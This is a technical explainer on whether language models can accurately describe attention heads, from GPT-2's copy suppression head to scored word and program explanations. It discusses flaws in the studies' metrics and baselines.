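| Version of the head | Weight on "love" | Change in score | Probability of "love" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | none | 0 | 73% |
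| Original | 0.60 | −1.8 | 31% |
| Sign reversed | 0.60 | +1.8 | 94% |

An explainer given only the weights has the same evidence for the heads in the last two rows. If it describes both as copying or both as suppressing, it is wrong about one of them.

GPT-2-small has heads that differ in much this way. In one test sentence, John and Mary go to a shop, and the text stops after "Mary gave a bottle of milk to". The model predicts "John". A few heads in layer 9, known as name movers, attend from the final "to" back to "John" and make "John" more likely. L10H7 then also attends from "to" to "John" but makes "John" less likely, though not by enough to change the prediction.

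At a second mention of "Barack", an induction head attends to the "Obama" that followed the first and promotes it as the next token. Olsson and colleagues had noticed other heads that attend to the same place but suppress "Obama". McDougall and colleagues suspected that these heads were also doing copy suppression, and L10H7 turned out to suppress such repetitions more strongly than any other head in GPT-2-small. An induction score calculated from attention weights cannot distinguish the two kinds of head, because both attend to the same place.

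An explainer can still guess correctly despite the sign-reversal argument. Among heads that act on the tokens they attend to, most copy them, so "copies" is a sensible guess for an unfamiliar head, but it would be wrong for L10H7. A recent explainer's training data may also include descriptions of L10H7. If the prompt names the head, a correct answer could come from that data, so anyone who repeats Henderson's test with a current model should leave the name out.

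### What the earlier layers had predicted

Statistics about attended tokens also leave out why L10H7 attends to them. The head responds to a prediction in the running sum, but an attention matrix records only which tokens attended to which, such as "and" to "love".

Three more examples from *Copy Suppression* show how misleading this can be. In a text about Adobe users who "picked easy-to-guess" passwords, the model is inclined to say "Adobe" again before "passwords". In a text about Beijing, it wants to follow "A university in" with "Beijing", although the next word is "Northeastern". After "stopped cocaine and", it wants to repeat "cocaine" instead of saying "alcohol". As a list of pairs, these cases would look roughly like this:

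- "guess" attends to "Adobe"
- "in" attends to "Beijing"
- "and" attends to "cocaine"

A reader who sees only the pairs might reasonably say that the head attends from unimportant words to names and other nouns. A careful reader who sees the full sentences could notice that each attended word is a plausible but wrong next word. An explainer might find this pattern too, since language models are trained to predict the next word. The experimenter could make it much easier to find by printing the subject model's current prediction beside each pair.

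The match doesn't have to be exact, which makes the pattern harder to spot. After attending to "prisons", L10H7 may suppress "prison" most strongly, and after attending to "Wrap" it may suppress "wrapping". McDougall and colleagues looked at cases where the attended token ranked among the ten most suppressed but not first. In 90% of them, the most suppressed token was a related form of the same word.

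### The limits of this demonstration

When Henderson presented AttentionData, he described the explainer's answer as a "first hypothesis" about a head. He warned users not to take attention patterns too literally, because they are part of a larger computation. He also said that the code might contain bugs and that he was unlikely to maintain it.

The demonstration covers one head, one answer and a model that OpenAI replaced long ago. Nobody scored the answer by using it to predict the head's attention on new text. The demonstration is therefore weak evidence about how often explainers go wrong. The sign-reversal argument is much stronger evidence because it applies to every head and every explainer.

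L10H7 is also unusually tidy, and McDougall and colleagues found no other head as clean when they looked at larger models. The published version of *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2024) adds that Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters do have copy suppression heads, but weaker ones. Most heads have no account as complete as L10H7's to compare with an explainer's answer.

Henderson noted that attention to the first token seemed "overly high" and thought this might be a bug. It was probably an ordinary attention sink. The notebook doesn't test this, but McDougall and colleagues excluded the start-of-text marker when they picked out the tokens L10H7 attended to most. Henderson suppressed the first token in his demonstration and called this an unprincipled hack. The choice is reasonable for L10H7, but it would hide the main behaviour of a head that actually uses the first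 token.

### OpenAI's attention-head explainer

OpenAI took a more disciplined approach to explanation in Transformer Debugger, a tool for investigating small language models that it released in March 2024. According to the project description on Ecosyste.ms' *openai/transformer-debugger*, the tool can help answer questions such as why a model produced one token instead of another or why a head attended to a certain token. Users see written explanations of the model's components, but they can also intervene in the model and see what changes, so they don't have to rely on a head's explanation alone.

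To explain a head, the tool finds the token pairs with the highest attention weights and prints each pair within its surrounding text. Double asterisks mark the token that receives the attention, and double square brackets mark the token that attends. The explainer isn't given the weights. It has to summarise the pairs in one sentence of the form "attends to X from Y".

The prompt also includes worked examples from GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the same model. One head "attends to the token 'golf' from golf-related tokens". Another attends from female-related words to their male counterparts, such as from "women" to "men".

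This format fixes some of the problems with Henderson's test. The surrounding text lets the explainer try to work out what the model was about to predict. The fixed sentence leaves no room for remarks about coherent text or claims about what the head writes. A perfect answer for L10H7 might be "attends to earlier words that are likely to come next from the word just before them". That answer would remain true if someone reversed the sign of the OV circuit, because it describes only where the head attends. The drawback is that readers don't learn what the head does with those words.

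The format doesn't guarantee a sensible answer either. Of 20 recent outputs on Neuronpedia, 11 mention the start of the text. Five of these report only that the first token attends to itself, which is true of every head in a causally masked model.

Four other explanations, all by GPT-4o, report attention *from* the start of the text to something later, such as the word "capital" or the first item in a list. The causal mask makes this impossible, and OpenAI's prompt for the explainer includes the rule that heads attend only to earlier tokens or to the same token.

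These outputs are not a fair test of how the explainer performs on heads, because Neuronpedia's users had applied it to features. Seventeen of the 20 describe features of the residual stream, which have one activation per token and do not attend to anything. The explainer supplied a "from" and a "to" because its sentence form requires them. The other three describe features of a layer's attention output, which are closer to the intended use, but each such feature can draw on several heads. Neuronpedia also labels a feature from the attention output of layer 10 in GPT-2-small, the layer that contains L10H7, as "references to statistical data or findings". That label comes from a different explainer, which works from one activation per token and does not describe which token attends to which.

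### What a stronger explainer could repair

A stronger explainer should avoid several of these mistakes. It could follow the instruction about the direction of attention, leave out remarks that fit any head, and not mention verbs when the data contain none. It might also flag the data as unsuitable, which would have been the best answer for most Neuronpedia features.

A newer model can improve an explanation without making it correct, as two outputs for the same feature, based on the same text about credit ratings, show. GPT-3.5 wrote that the feature "attends to the presence of sovereign credit ratings in the text", which ignores half of the required format. GPT-4o wrote that it attends to financial organisations "from their corresponding ratings or outlooks". This answer is more specific and follows the format, but it describes a relation between tokens that the feature, which is in the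 residual stream, does not have.

In its 2023 work on neurons, OpenAI found that more capable explainers had higher average explanation scores. Scores also rose when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them. A similar procedure could help with L10H7. If an explainer first proposed that the head prefers names, it could request texts in which the model was about to repeat an ordinary noun, and the new attention weights would show that the head attends to ordinary nouns too.

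If the explainer received only attention weights, adding more texts would not reveal the suppression, because a sign-reversed head would give the same weights on every text. The explainer would need some information about what the head writes, such as which tokens' scores it raises and lowers. HeadVis, the browsing tool from Luger and colleagues, displays such information beside the attention patterns.

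People face the same limit. McDougall and colleagues believed for a long time that where L10H7 attended depended almost entirely on the model's predictions, because every experiment they had run supported that view. They discovered their mistake only when they intervened on the query and removed everything except the predictions.

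## Do written explanations predict a head's activity on new text?

Neo and colleagues tested hundreds of explanations that GPT-4 wrote for attention heads by using them to predict the heads' activity on new text. On average, the predictions were only slightly better than chance, although some explanations worked very well. Nobody tested GPT-3.5's account of L10H7 this way.

They studied three sizes of GPT-2 and two models from Pythia, a family of open models built for research. Most of the details below concern GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters.

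### Choosing neurons and prompts

A head's output is a vector with no obvious meaning, so Neo and colleagues linked it to something easier to read. Some neurons in the late feed-forward layers have output weights that closely match the vector of a single token. When such a neuron fires, the model becomes more likely to produce that token. To find these "next-token neurons", they compared each neuron's output weights, w_out, with the vector e of every token t in the vocabulary and kept the largest dot product:

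s = maxₜ (w_out · eₜ)

In GPT-2 Large, the study took the 40 neurons with the highest s in each of the last five layers. For example, one of these neurons promotes "go" and another promotes "as".

They then ran 10,000 texts from the Pile, a mixed collection that includes books, code and academic papers, through the model and kept the 20 texts that activated each neuron most strongly. They shortened each text from the beginning for as long as the neuron kept at least 80% of its original activation. A news article about a new baseball stadium in Oakland shrank to "while baseball stadiums can come and", with "go" as the next word. They threw out any text still longer than 100 tokens.

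### What "active" means

For each prompt, Neo and colleagues measured how much every head contributed to the neuron. The contribution is the dot product of the head's output, h, with the neuron's input weights:

contribution = h · w_in

A head counted as active on a prompt if its contribution was at least two standard deviations above the mean for all heads. If the mean were 0.1 and the standard deviation 0.2, a head would need a contribution of at least 0.5.

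Whether a head is "active" therefore depends on what it contributes to this neuron, not where it attends. A head can put 90% of its attention on one word and still be inactive if what it writes has no effect on the neuron. Reversing the sign of the OV circuit would make an active head inactive by turning its contribution negative, but would leave its attention weights unchanged.

The threshold picks out only large positive contributions, so a head that strongly suppresses the neuron counts as inactive, just like a head that has no effect on it.

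### Writing and testing the explanations

Neo and colleagues kept the heads that were active on 25% to 75% of a neuron's prompts, so that each head had both active and inactive examples. They gave GPT-4 both sets, told it which token the head helps to predict, and asked it to explain what makes the head active by completing a sentence that began "This attention head is active when the document".

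One head linked to the "as" neuron was active on prompts including "will be available as early as" and "would reach as high as". It was inactive on others, including "other kinds of work, such as". GPT-4's explanation was that the head responds to phrases that give an approximate time, a possible range, or a comparison with some speed or level.

Including inactive examples improves on the prompts in the previous section, which showed only where a head attended strongly. The explainer can now rule out that this head responds to every "as". But GPT-4 saw no attention weights, so its explanation describes only the texts in which the head helps to produce "as". In those texts, the head could be attending to the adjective, to the first "as" or to something else.

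Each explanation also applies to one head paired with one neuron. In the paper, head 519 of GPT-2 Large, paired with the "number" neuron, responds to rankings such as "peaked at number one". An illustration of the method pairs the same head number with the "as" neuron and gives an explanation about approximate ranges. Neither explanation describes everything the head does.

To test an explanation, Neo and colleagues collected ten new prompts, from a separate part of the Pile, that strongly excited the same neuron. GPT-4, now acting as the scorer, received the explanation and one new prompt at a time, and predicted, yes or no, whether the head would be active. The researchers compared these predictions with the head's measured activity.

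The explanations often quoted phrases from the original prompts, which could make the scorer's task easier. In one example, the explanation for a head linked to "only" quoted "for informational purposes only" and "for entertainment purposes only", and the new prompt ended in "for illustrative purposes only". The scorer could get this prompt right by matching the wording, without using the general description.

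### The head explanation score

Neo and colleagues describe their head explanation score as the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. The first is the share of active prompts that the scorer identifies, and the second is the share of inactive prompts that it identifies:

½ × (TP/(TP + FN) + TN/(TN + FP))

TP and TN are the numbers of prompts that the scorer correctly calls active and inactive. FP counts inactive prompts that it calls active, and FN counts active prompts that it calls inactive. But the formula printed in the paper is different:

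½ × (TP/(TP + FP) + TN/(TN + FN))

This version averages the precision of the scorer's two answers: the fraction of the prompts it called active that were active, and the fraction of the prompts it called inactive that were inactive.

The difference can be large. Suppose an explainer describes the "as" head too narrowly, saying it is active when a text mentions how early something may happen. The ten prompts below are invented.

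| Prompt | Head | Scorer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The museum could reopen as early as | Active | Active |
| Gusts may reach speeds as high as | Active | Inactive |
| Return tickets cost as little as | Active | Inactive |
| The hall can seat as many as | Active | Inactive |
| Some roots grow as deep as | Active | Inactive |
| Citrus fruits such as | Inactive | Inactive |
| She spent a year working as | Inactive | Inactive |
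| He is better known as | Inactive | Inactive |
| Her coat was the same colour as | Inactive | Inactive |
| The children dressed up as | Inactive | Inactive |

Here TP is 1, FP is 0, TN is 5 and FN is 4. The true positive rate is 1/5 and the true negative rate is 5/5, so their average is 0.60. The printed formula gives ½ × (1/1 + 5/9), or 0.78. Its result is higher because the scorer was right the one time it answered "active", even though it missed four of the five active prompts.

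With only ten prompts, a single answer can also change the scores a lot. If the scorer had called "Citrus fruits such as" active too, both versions would have given 0.50, the level of chance, and the printed score would have fallen there from 0.78.

A scorer that learns nothing from an explanation may call every prompt active. If seven of the ten prompts are active, the average of the two rates is 0.50, which is the right score for a useless explanation. In the printed formula, however, the second fraction becomes 0/0. Neo and colleagues' rule for such cases was to use the other fraction alone, which would give the same explanation a score of 0.70.

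That rule also suggests that their results use the printed formula, since only that formula can leave a fraction undefined. They dropped any test set whose prompts were all active or all inactive, so the two true rates are always defined.

### Slightly better than chance

Random guessing scores about 0.5 on average under either formula. With 20 prompts per explanation, the mean score for GPT-2 Large was 0.575. If half of the test prompts are active, that is fewer than six correct answers out of ten, compared with five for guessing.

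The number of examples made almost no difference. The mean was 0.571 with 10 prompts, 0.575 with 20 and 0.565 with 30. Neo and colleagues chose 20 as the best setting, but the three means are so close that chance could account for their order.

They then repeated the procedure with neurons picked at random from the same five layers, which need not promote any particular token. They also tested the other subject models.

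| Subject model | Neurons | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Top 40 per layer, last 5 layers | 0.575 |
| GPT-2 Large | Random 20 per layer, last 5 layers | 0.558 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Top 20, last 4 layers | 0.610 |
| GPT-2 Small | Top 20, last 3 layers | 0.650 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Top 20, last 4 layers | 0.574 |
| Pythia 160M | Top 20, last 3 layers | 0.621 |

Choosing next-token neurons raised the mean score for GPT-2 Large by only 0.017. The difference between the two sets of scores was statistically significant, with a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹², but with hundreds of scores in each set, even a small difference can produce a tiny p-value.

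Neo and colleagues treat the random neurons as a baseline for chance, but comparing against them tests only how much the choice of neuron matters. Explanations for random neurons could also score above chance, because a head may well contribute to a random neuron only in certain contexts, and GPT-4 may describe those contexts correctly. An experimenter could measure how much the explanations contribute by swapping them between heads linked to the same neuron and seeing how far the scores fall. Neo and colleagues report no such test.

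Scores were higher for the smaller models in both families, but the experiments on them used fewer neurons from fewer layers, so heads in smaller models may not be easier to explain. The random baseline score of 0.558 comes only from GPT-2 Large, so part of the gap between it and GPT-2 Small's 0.650 is due to the difference in models.

### The heads that GPT-4 explained well

Individual scores vary widely around the mean, from 0 to 1. GPT-4 did best when the active prompts shared a phrase or a meaning that the inactive ones lacked. One head in GPT-2 Large helps predict "together" in "Taken together" at the start of a sentence. Two heads contribute to the same "number" neuron in different contexts, one for rankings and the other for identification or contact numbers, such as "passport number". GPT-2 Medium has a similar pair for "day", with one head active for "one day" and the other for "present-day".

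In another example, GPT-4 wrote that a head linked to "way" responds to "all the way" when it describes a complete path or extent, but not to idioms such as "put it this way". The scorer then correctly classified all eight new prompts that the paper prints, three active and five inactive. This is weaker evidence than eight distinct prompts would give, because two of the inactive ones, "about why things are the way" and "why things are the way", are nearly identical.

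Even a successful explanation may describe the wrong property. GPT-4 explained the "as" head by meaning (times, ranges and levels), while Neo and colleagues describe it by form, as active in phrases with an adjective between two uses of "as". Both accounts fit "as early as" and "as high as". A prompt like "as brave as" could help distinguish the two accounts, because it has this form but gives no time, range or measurable level.

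Earlier work on BERT found that a neuron can appear to respond to one thing in one dataset and to something else in another. Neo and colleagues counted how many of the Pile's component datasets each set of prompts came from. All 50 reported sets drew on at least two, and most on four or more, so the explanations are less likely to describe only one type of text. But every prompt was among those that activated a neuron most strongly, so the scores don't show what the heads do when the neuron is only weakly active.

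### Does removing the head change the prediction?

Neo and colleagues also zero-ablated selected heads in the three GPT-2 models and measured how far the probability of the neuron's token fell. The probability fell more on prompts where the head was active than where it was inactive. The difference was statistically significant in every model, with p-values from about 10⁻⁵ in GPT-2 Small to 10⁻²³ in GPT-2 Large.

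The changes were small compared with the original probabilities. Neo and colleagues suggest that other heads may be active in the same contexts, or that backup heads may take over when one is missing.

The result supports their measure of activity, since a head that contributes strongly to the "go" neuron tends to make "go" a little more likely. It provides little support for GPT-4's explanations, because the comparison sorts prompts only by whether the head was active. The result would have been the same even if every explanation were wrong.

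### Missing a repeated phrase

When Neo and colleagues looked through the explanations for clear errors, they found a group of heads that GPT-4 consistently failed to explain. These heads were active only when a prompt repeated an earlier phrase that led up to the neuron's token, the kind of text on which induction heads work. For one such head, one active prompt repeated "huge amounts of money to go there", another repeated "How many minutes are there", and a third repeated "accustomed - is there".

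A person who reads these prompts together can easily see the repetition, but GPT-4 pointed to "a more complex context or multiple ideas and events".

Neo and colleagues attribute the failure to where the evidence appears. A phrase like "as early as" or a shared topic turns up in several active prompts, so an explainer can find it by looking for what the prompts have in common. In the repetition prompts, each phrase is different, and their subjects (money, minutes and becoming accustomed) are unrelated. An explainer can find the repetition only by comparing two parts of the same prompt. GPT-4 missed it because it looked for a meaning shared across prompts.

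In other cases, GPT-4's explanation was that these heads respond to longer texts. The examples often fit this explanation, but as a side effect of how the researchers had shortened them. Cutting the first occurrence of a phrase would probably have lowered the neuron's activation, so the shortening stopped early and left a longer prompt. The researchers prepared the test prompts in the same way, so using length to predict activity might have given correct results for some of them.

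Attention weights could have helped here. If the heads were induction heads, they would have attended from the second "How many minutes are" to the earlier "there". Seeing this link would have given the explainer direct evidence of the repetition, instead of leaving it to find the repetition in the text. A worked example of a repetition head in the prompt might also have helped. Neo and colleagues gave GPT-4 no worked examples and suggest adding some in future work.

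Newer explainers can still miss patterns in spelling. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, to explain features rather than heads. It described one feature as responding to "short substrings", but the feature responds to tokens that end in "u".

### Later tests

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with a stronger explainer. Feldhus and Kopf's 2025 survey lists only one other project that used a language model to describe attention heads, and it started from the heads' weights instead of their activity on texts. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, but they let the models run their own experiments and compared the models' answers with known roles.

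Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later test in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*. They split the QK and OV circuits of every head in Llama 3.2-1B into separate directions, ranked by strength, and had a language model explain the top three of each kind. A scorer then used each explanation to pick out, from a set of 28 texts, 8 that activated the direction.

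Some explanations predicted activity almost perfectly. In one head in layer 11, a direction on the query side responds to festivals such as Christmas, and its partner on the key side responds to months, holidays and seasonal events. The two explanations had F1 scores of 0.96 and 1.00. When Cho and colleagues removed this pair, the head's attention from "pumpkin" to "Halloween" weakened, which is evidence beyond the scores that the pair affects where the head attends.

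Many other explanations scored zero. Cho and colleagues suggest that those directions may have abstract or functional roles that an explainer looking for literal content cannot describe. Scores in the middle are hard to interpret because the paper gives 0.143 as the F1 of random prediction, but a scorer that called all 28 texts active would get 0.44.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of repeated phrases more directly. The researchers trained a substitute for each attention layer of Pythia 160M, with about 6,000 very narrow heads in place of the original 12. Each narrow head has a single activation per token, and the researchers can trace how much every earlier token contributed to it. Their list of automated explanations includes "Induction for last names" and "Induction in Italian".

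These labels suggest that an explainer can recognise repetition when shown which earlier tokens mattered. The task was also easier than GPT-4's, because the examples for a head that handles only last names share a topic as well as a structure. Explanation scores still fell in the deeper layers. He and colleagues suggest that the heads there may mix more behaviours, or that the explanation method works poorly for links between distant tokens.

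## Can an explanation of attention be written as a program and tested?

An explanation in words has to be interpreted before anyone can test it. In the experiment by Neo and colleagues, GPT-4 had to decide what each explanation implied for a new prompt, so a wrong prediction could come from a bad explanation or from GPT-4 misreading a good one. Hayes and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by asking the explainer for Python code. A program makes the same prediction whoever runs it, and it predicts every weight in the attention matrix instead of answering yes or no. An experimenter can also replace the head's attention in the subject model with the program's and see whether the model still works.

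### What the explainer sees and writes

The prompt lists a head's strongest token pairs, with each token's position, on sentences from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The positions let the explainer look for patterns based on distance as well as on words. The explainer has to write a function that takes a sentence and returns a full attention matrix, and the prompt includes a warning that the function will run on new sentences.

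The function can call existing software, including spaCy, a library that labels parts of speech and works out which words depend on which. SpaCy's parser is usually a small neural network, so a program that relies on it is readable only down to that call.

A very simple program might look like this invented one:

```python
def predict(tokens):
    n = len(tokens)
    A = np.zeros((n, n))
    for i in range(n):
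        A[i, 0] += 0.8              # the first token
        A[i, max(i - 1, 0)] += 0.2  # the previous token
    return A
```

It makes the specific, though possibly wrong, claim that every token puts 80% of its attention on the first token of the text and 20% on the previous token.

Hayes, Andreas and Li published three early examples in *ViewLLM*, a 2025 project page. One makes each token attend to the next token, which is possible only in a model without a causal mask, such as BERT. Another spreads each token's attention evenly over the punctuation marks that follow it. The third links each word to its grammatical dependents in both directions.

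A careful reader can find a mistake in the grammar program. It takes each word's number in the sentence, adds one for BERT's opening marker, and treats the result as the token's position. If BERT splits a word into two tokens, every later link is one position too early. The prompt in the 2026 work includes functions that match words to tokens, which should prevent this error.

Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, wrote the final set of programs, and Hayes and colleagues also list GPT-4o as an explainer. Code that did not run scored zero. When the code ran, they showed the explainer the real and predicted attention for the sentences on which the program had done best and worst, and asked for one revision. They then kept whichever version did better on held-out stories. The process used fewer than 4,000 candidate programs and about 35 million input tokens.

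### Intersection over union

To score a program, Hayes and colleagues compared the real matrix A with the predicted matrix Â using intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = Σ min(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ) / Σ max(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ)

The score is the sum of the smaller of the two matrices' weights for every pair of tokens, divided by the sum of the larger weights. Identical matrices score 1, and matrices with no nonzero weights in the same place score 0.

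Suppose a head's true weights on three tokens are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The table scores four possible predictions.

| Predicted row | Sum of smaller weights | Sum of larger weights | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.70 | 1.30 | 0.54 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.82 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.63 | 1.37 | 0.46 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 0.11 |

Because both rows sum to 1, the two sums add up to 2. If m is the share of the attention that the program puts in the right place, then IoU = m/(2 − m). A score of 0.54 therefore means that the program puts 70% of the attention in the right place.

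The score depends mostly on the largest weights. The prediction of 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 puts the two smaller weights in the wrong order and still scores 0.82. This matters for heads that put most of their attention on the first token and distribute the rest in a more specific way. If a head puts 82% of its weight on the first token, a program that always predicts the first token scores 0.69 without describing anything else the head does.

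### How well the programs fit

Hayes and colleagues tested BERT-base, GPT-2-small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. They scored two programs for each head. The "intended" program is the one the explainer wrote from that head's data, and the "best" program is the highest-scoring one in the library of programs for all heads in the same model.

The abstract gives a *median* IoU of 70% for the best model. The main text and the appendix give *means*, which differ from each other.

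| Model | Best program, main text | Best program, appendix | Intended program, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3B | 0.79 | Not run | Not run |

According to the main text, using the best program instead of the intended one raised the mean by 0.15 for GPT-2 and 0.39 for TinyLlama. These gains match the appendix figures, so the lower averages are safer for comparing the two kinds of program.

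Llama-3B's score is also uncertain because the appendix and the main text conflict. If the model's median is no higher than 0.70 and its mean is 0.79, the better-fitting half of its heads must average at least 0.88. But the appendix describes Llama-3B's scores as generally moderate and contrasts them with high-confidence matches in GPT-2, while the main text reports that fit improves with model size. Hayes and colleagues suspect that heads in larger models have narrower functions, which are easier to write as programs. Fit may also improve because larger models have more heads that mostly attend to the first token. In Llama-3B, a few kinds of program fit nearly all the heads best.

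The best programs beat three baselines in every model. One baseline put each token's full attention on a randomly chosen token, another put all tokens' attention on the same random token, and the third spread attention evenly. None of these is hard to beat if a head strongly prefers the first token. A program that always predicts the first token would have been a more informative baseline for the three models that generate text.

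The programs fit BERT worst, with low scores for most of its heads. Hayes and colleagues think this is because BERT's tokens attend in both directions, which allows more complicated patterns. Some programs also predict structure that the real attention matrix lacks, such as a diagonal line for one BERT head.

Even outside BERT, many heads score below 0.60, and many of the high-scoring programs are not very complex. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) similarly found that fairly simple rules approximated some features of attention layers well, but that other features were hard to describe with concise rules.

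### The best program usually came from another head

The explainer's program for a head was the best one available for only 6 of GPT-2's 144 heads (4.2%) and 1 of TinyLlama's 704 (0.1%).

Some of this is expected. If a library contains 50 nearly identical first-token programs, a head's own version will rarely rank first, even if it is almost as good as the one that does. So the percentages alone don't show that the intended programs were bad.

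If programs had no advantage on the heads they were meant for, each model would still have about one head where the intended program scored best by chance, assuming the library has one program per head. GPT-2 had six such heads, so seeing a head's data helped a little. TinyLlama had one, as expected by chance.

The gaps in IoU support the same conclusion. In TinyLlama, the mean rose from 0.28 to 0.67, far too much for near-ties to explain. An IoU of 0.28 means that a program puts only about 44% of the attention in the right place. Someone who asked the explainer about only one TinyLlama head would usually have received a poor description, even after a round of revision.

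The explainer was therefore more useful for suggesting patterns that occur somewhere in the model than for describing the particular head it was shown. Much of the explanation came from searching the library for programs that matched each head. An ordinary computer can compare all 704 programs with all 704 heads, but doing the same for explanations in words would mean asking a scorer about nearly 500,000 combinations, each on several texts.

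A program that fits many heads describes only what they have in common. Hayes and colleagues warn that heads in the same category can differ substantially, for example when they usually attend to the first token but occasionally do something else. A shared program is likely to miss the occasional behaviour, which may be the interesting part.

These results also strengthen the case for swapping explanations in words between heads, to see whether their scores fall.

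### Replacing heads with programs

A program can match most of a head's attention and still miss the part the model needs. To check this, Hayes and colleagues replaced heads' attention matrices with the programs' predictions while the model ran, going from the heads with the highest IoU to the lowest.

They measured the damage on TinyStories by perplexity, which reflects how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. When programs replaced 25% of the heads, perplexity rose by as little as 16% on average, which would raise a perplexity of 10 to 11.6.

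They compared this with deleting the same heads, in the same order, by zero ablation, and with giving each head a random program from the wrong category. The explainer had used the descriptions in the code to sort the programs into six categories, such as first-token and syntactic.

Wrong-category programs raised perplexity by more than 1,000% once they had replaced 5% to 10% of the heads. Deleting the heads did much less harm. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, the best-fit programs did less harm than deletion at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the best-fit programs and deletion had indistinguishable effects until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted, after which the programs did less harm.

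A wrong program can be worse than deleting the head, because it replaces only the attention weights, and the head's OV circuit still produces output from whichever tokens the program attends to. Suppose a head puts 95% of its attention on the first token, whose OV output has length 0.1, and 5% on a token whose OV output has length 1. The head writes a vector of length at most 0.145, so deleting it changes little. A program that wrongly puts all the attention on the previous token, whose OV output has length 1, makes the head write an incorrect vector about seven times as long.

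Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this kind of damage "spoofing". Replacing a component can remove information that later layers need, and spoofing occurs when the replacement also inserts false information that disrupts their computation. The wrong-category result shows that attending to the wrong tokens is harmful. It does not show that the right program captures anything subtle, because the important difference may be whether the head attends to the first token or to anything else.

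The categories are also less distinct than their names suggest. Hayes and colleagues checked whether the average patterns of every pair of categories had an IoU below 0.4, and all three models failed. Some "wrong" programs may therefore have been partly right, which probably made the wrong-category results look better than they should. So this overlap doesn't explain the huge rise in perplexity, but it does mean the experiment can't establish that a head's category is what matters.

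### Why the early replacements prove little

The heads with the highest IoU tend to be the easiest to describe, and many probably attend mostly to an attention sink. A program that attends only to the first token reproduces such a head almost perfectly, but deleting the head is nearly harmless too. Hayes and colleagues explain the overlap between programs and deletion in TinyLlama this way.

Other research supports this. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 14 models, including Llama-3.2-3B. On average, they could zero more than 12% of the heads and keep accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, within 1% of the original. They chose the heads separately for each input, so the same 12% are not necessarily always useless. The size of a head's output relative to others in its layer was usually the best guide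 to which heads they could remove. Judging heads only by their attention to the first token missed some inactive ones.

The same problem affects the correlation between fit and damage. Hayes and colleagues found that replacing a head with a program raises perplexity less when the program's IoU is higher. Faithful programs should produce this correlation, but sink heads would help to produce it anyway, because they are easy to fit and losing them does little damage.

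The stronger evidence comes from cases where deleting heads harms the model and replacing them with programs harms it less. This happens in GPT-2 and Llama-3B, and in TinyLlama after the first quarter of the heads have been replaced. Even in these cases, deletion is a weak baseline, because setting a head's output to zero can itself disrupt later layers.

To measure how much of the damage from zeroing could be avoided, Li and Janson replaced the output of each component of GPT-2-small with the constant that disturbed the model's predictions least. This constant, like zero, contains no information about the text. On sentences of the "John and Mary went to the store" type, the best constant for the median component did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing and 33% as much as mean ablation. A program could therefore do better than zero ablation partly by keeping a head's output at a normal size.

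### Does the program need to read the text?

Giving a head a fixed attention matrix can also work better than deleting the head. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) averaged each head's attention matrices over many texts and used the average for every input. Each head still passes on information from the current text, but its attention weights no longer depend on the text's content.

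They tested BERT and two similar model families on six language tasks, with a small trained classifier on top of each frozen model. Replacing half of the matrices caused little or no loss in almost all cases, and replacing all of them reduced performance by 8% on average. The table shows scores on two of the tasks for RoBERTa-base with every head replaced or zeroed, where higher is better.

| Attention in RoBERTa-base | Recognising names | Judging grammaticality |
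|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| Fixed averages | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| Zeroed | 0.57 | 0.09 |

On the names task, using fixed average attention recovers almost all the performance lost by setting attention to zero. On the grammaticality task, it recovers much of the loss, but the remaining gap shows that RoBERTa also needs attention that responds to the text.

Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, obtained a similar result in models that generate text. Halfway through training, they found the heads whose attention varied least between texts and replaced it with a fixed pattern:

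weight(i, j) ∝ exp(α(j) + ρ(i − j))

Here α is a head's preference for the token at position j, such as the first token, and ρ is its preference for tokens a certain distance back. The formula does not use the words themselves. Fixing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by 0.77% in a model with 124 million parameters and by 0.51% in one with about a billion.

These increases can't be compared with the 16% from Hayes and colleagues, because the rest of the network had half of its training left to adapt to the change. Li and colleagues also found that the choice of fixed pattern made little difference when they replaced at most 25% of the heads. One pattern used random preferences for positions and distances.

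A positional program is still a good explanation of a head that is really positional. But when a program also refers to verbs or names, its success against deletion is no evidence that those parts of the code are right, because the position-based parts may account for all of that success. Hayes and colleagues could have tested this by comparing their programs with each head's average matrix, but they did not. Another test would be to run each program on a different sentence with the same number of tokens and insert the resulting matrix. If the subject model did just as well, the program's references to particular words would be adding nothing.

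### Six benchmarks

The programs were derived from children's stories, and a head may behave differently on other text. Luger and colleagues found that a head's behaviour on a narrow task rarely matches its behaviour on text in general. Hayes and colleagues therefore also tested the altered models on six sets of multiple-choice questions about science, everyday physics, social situations, and cause and effect.

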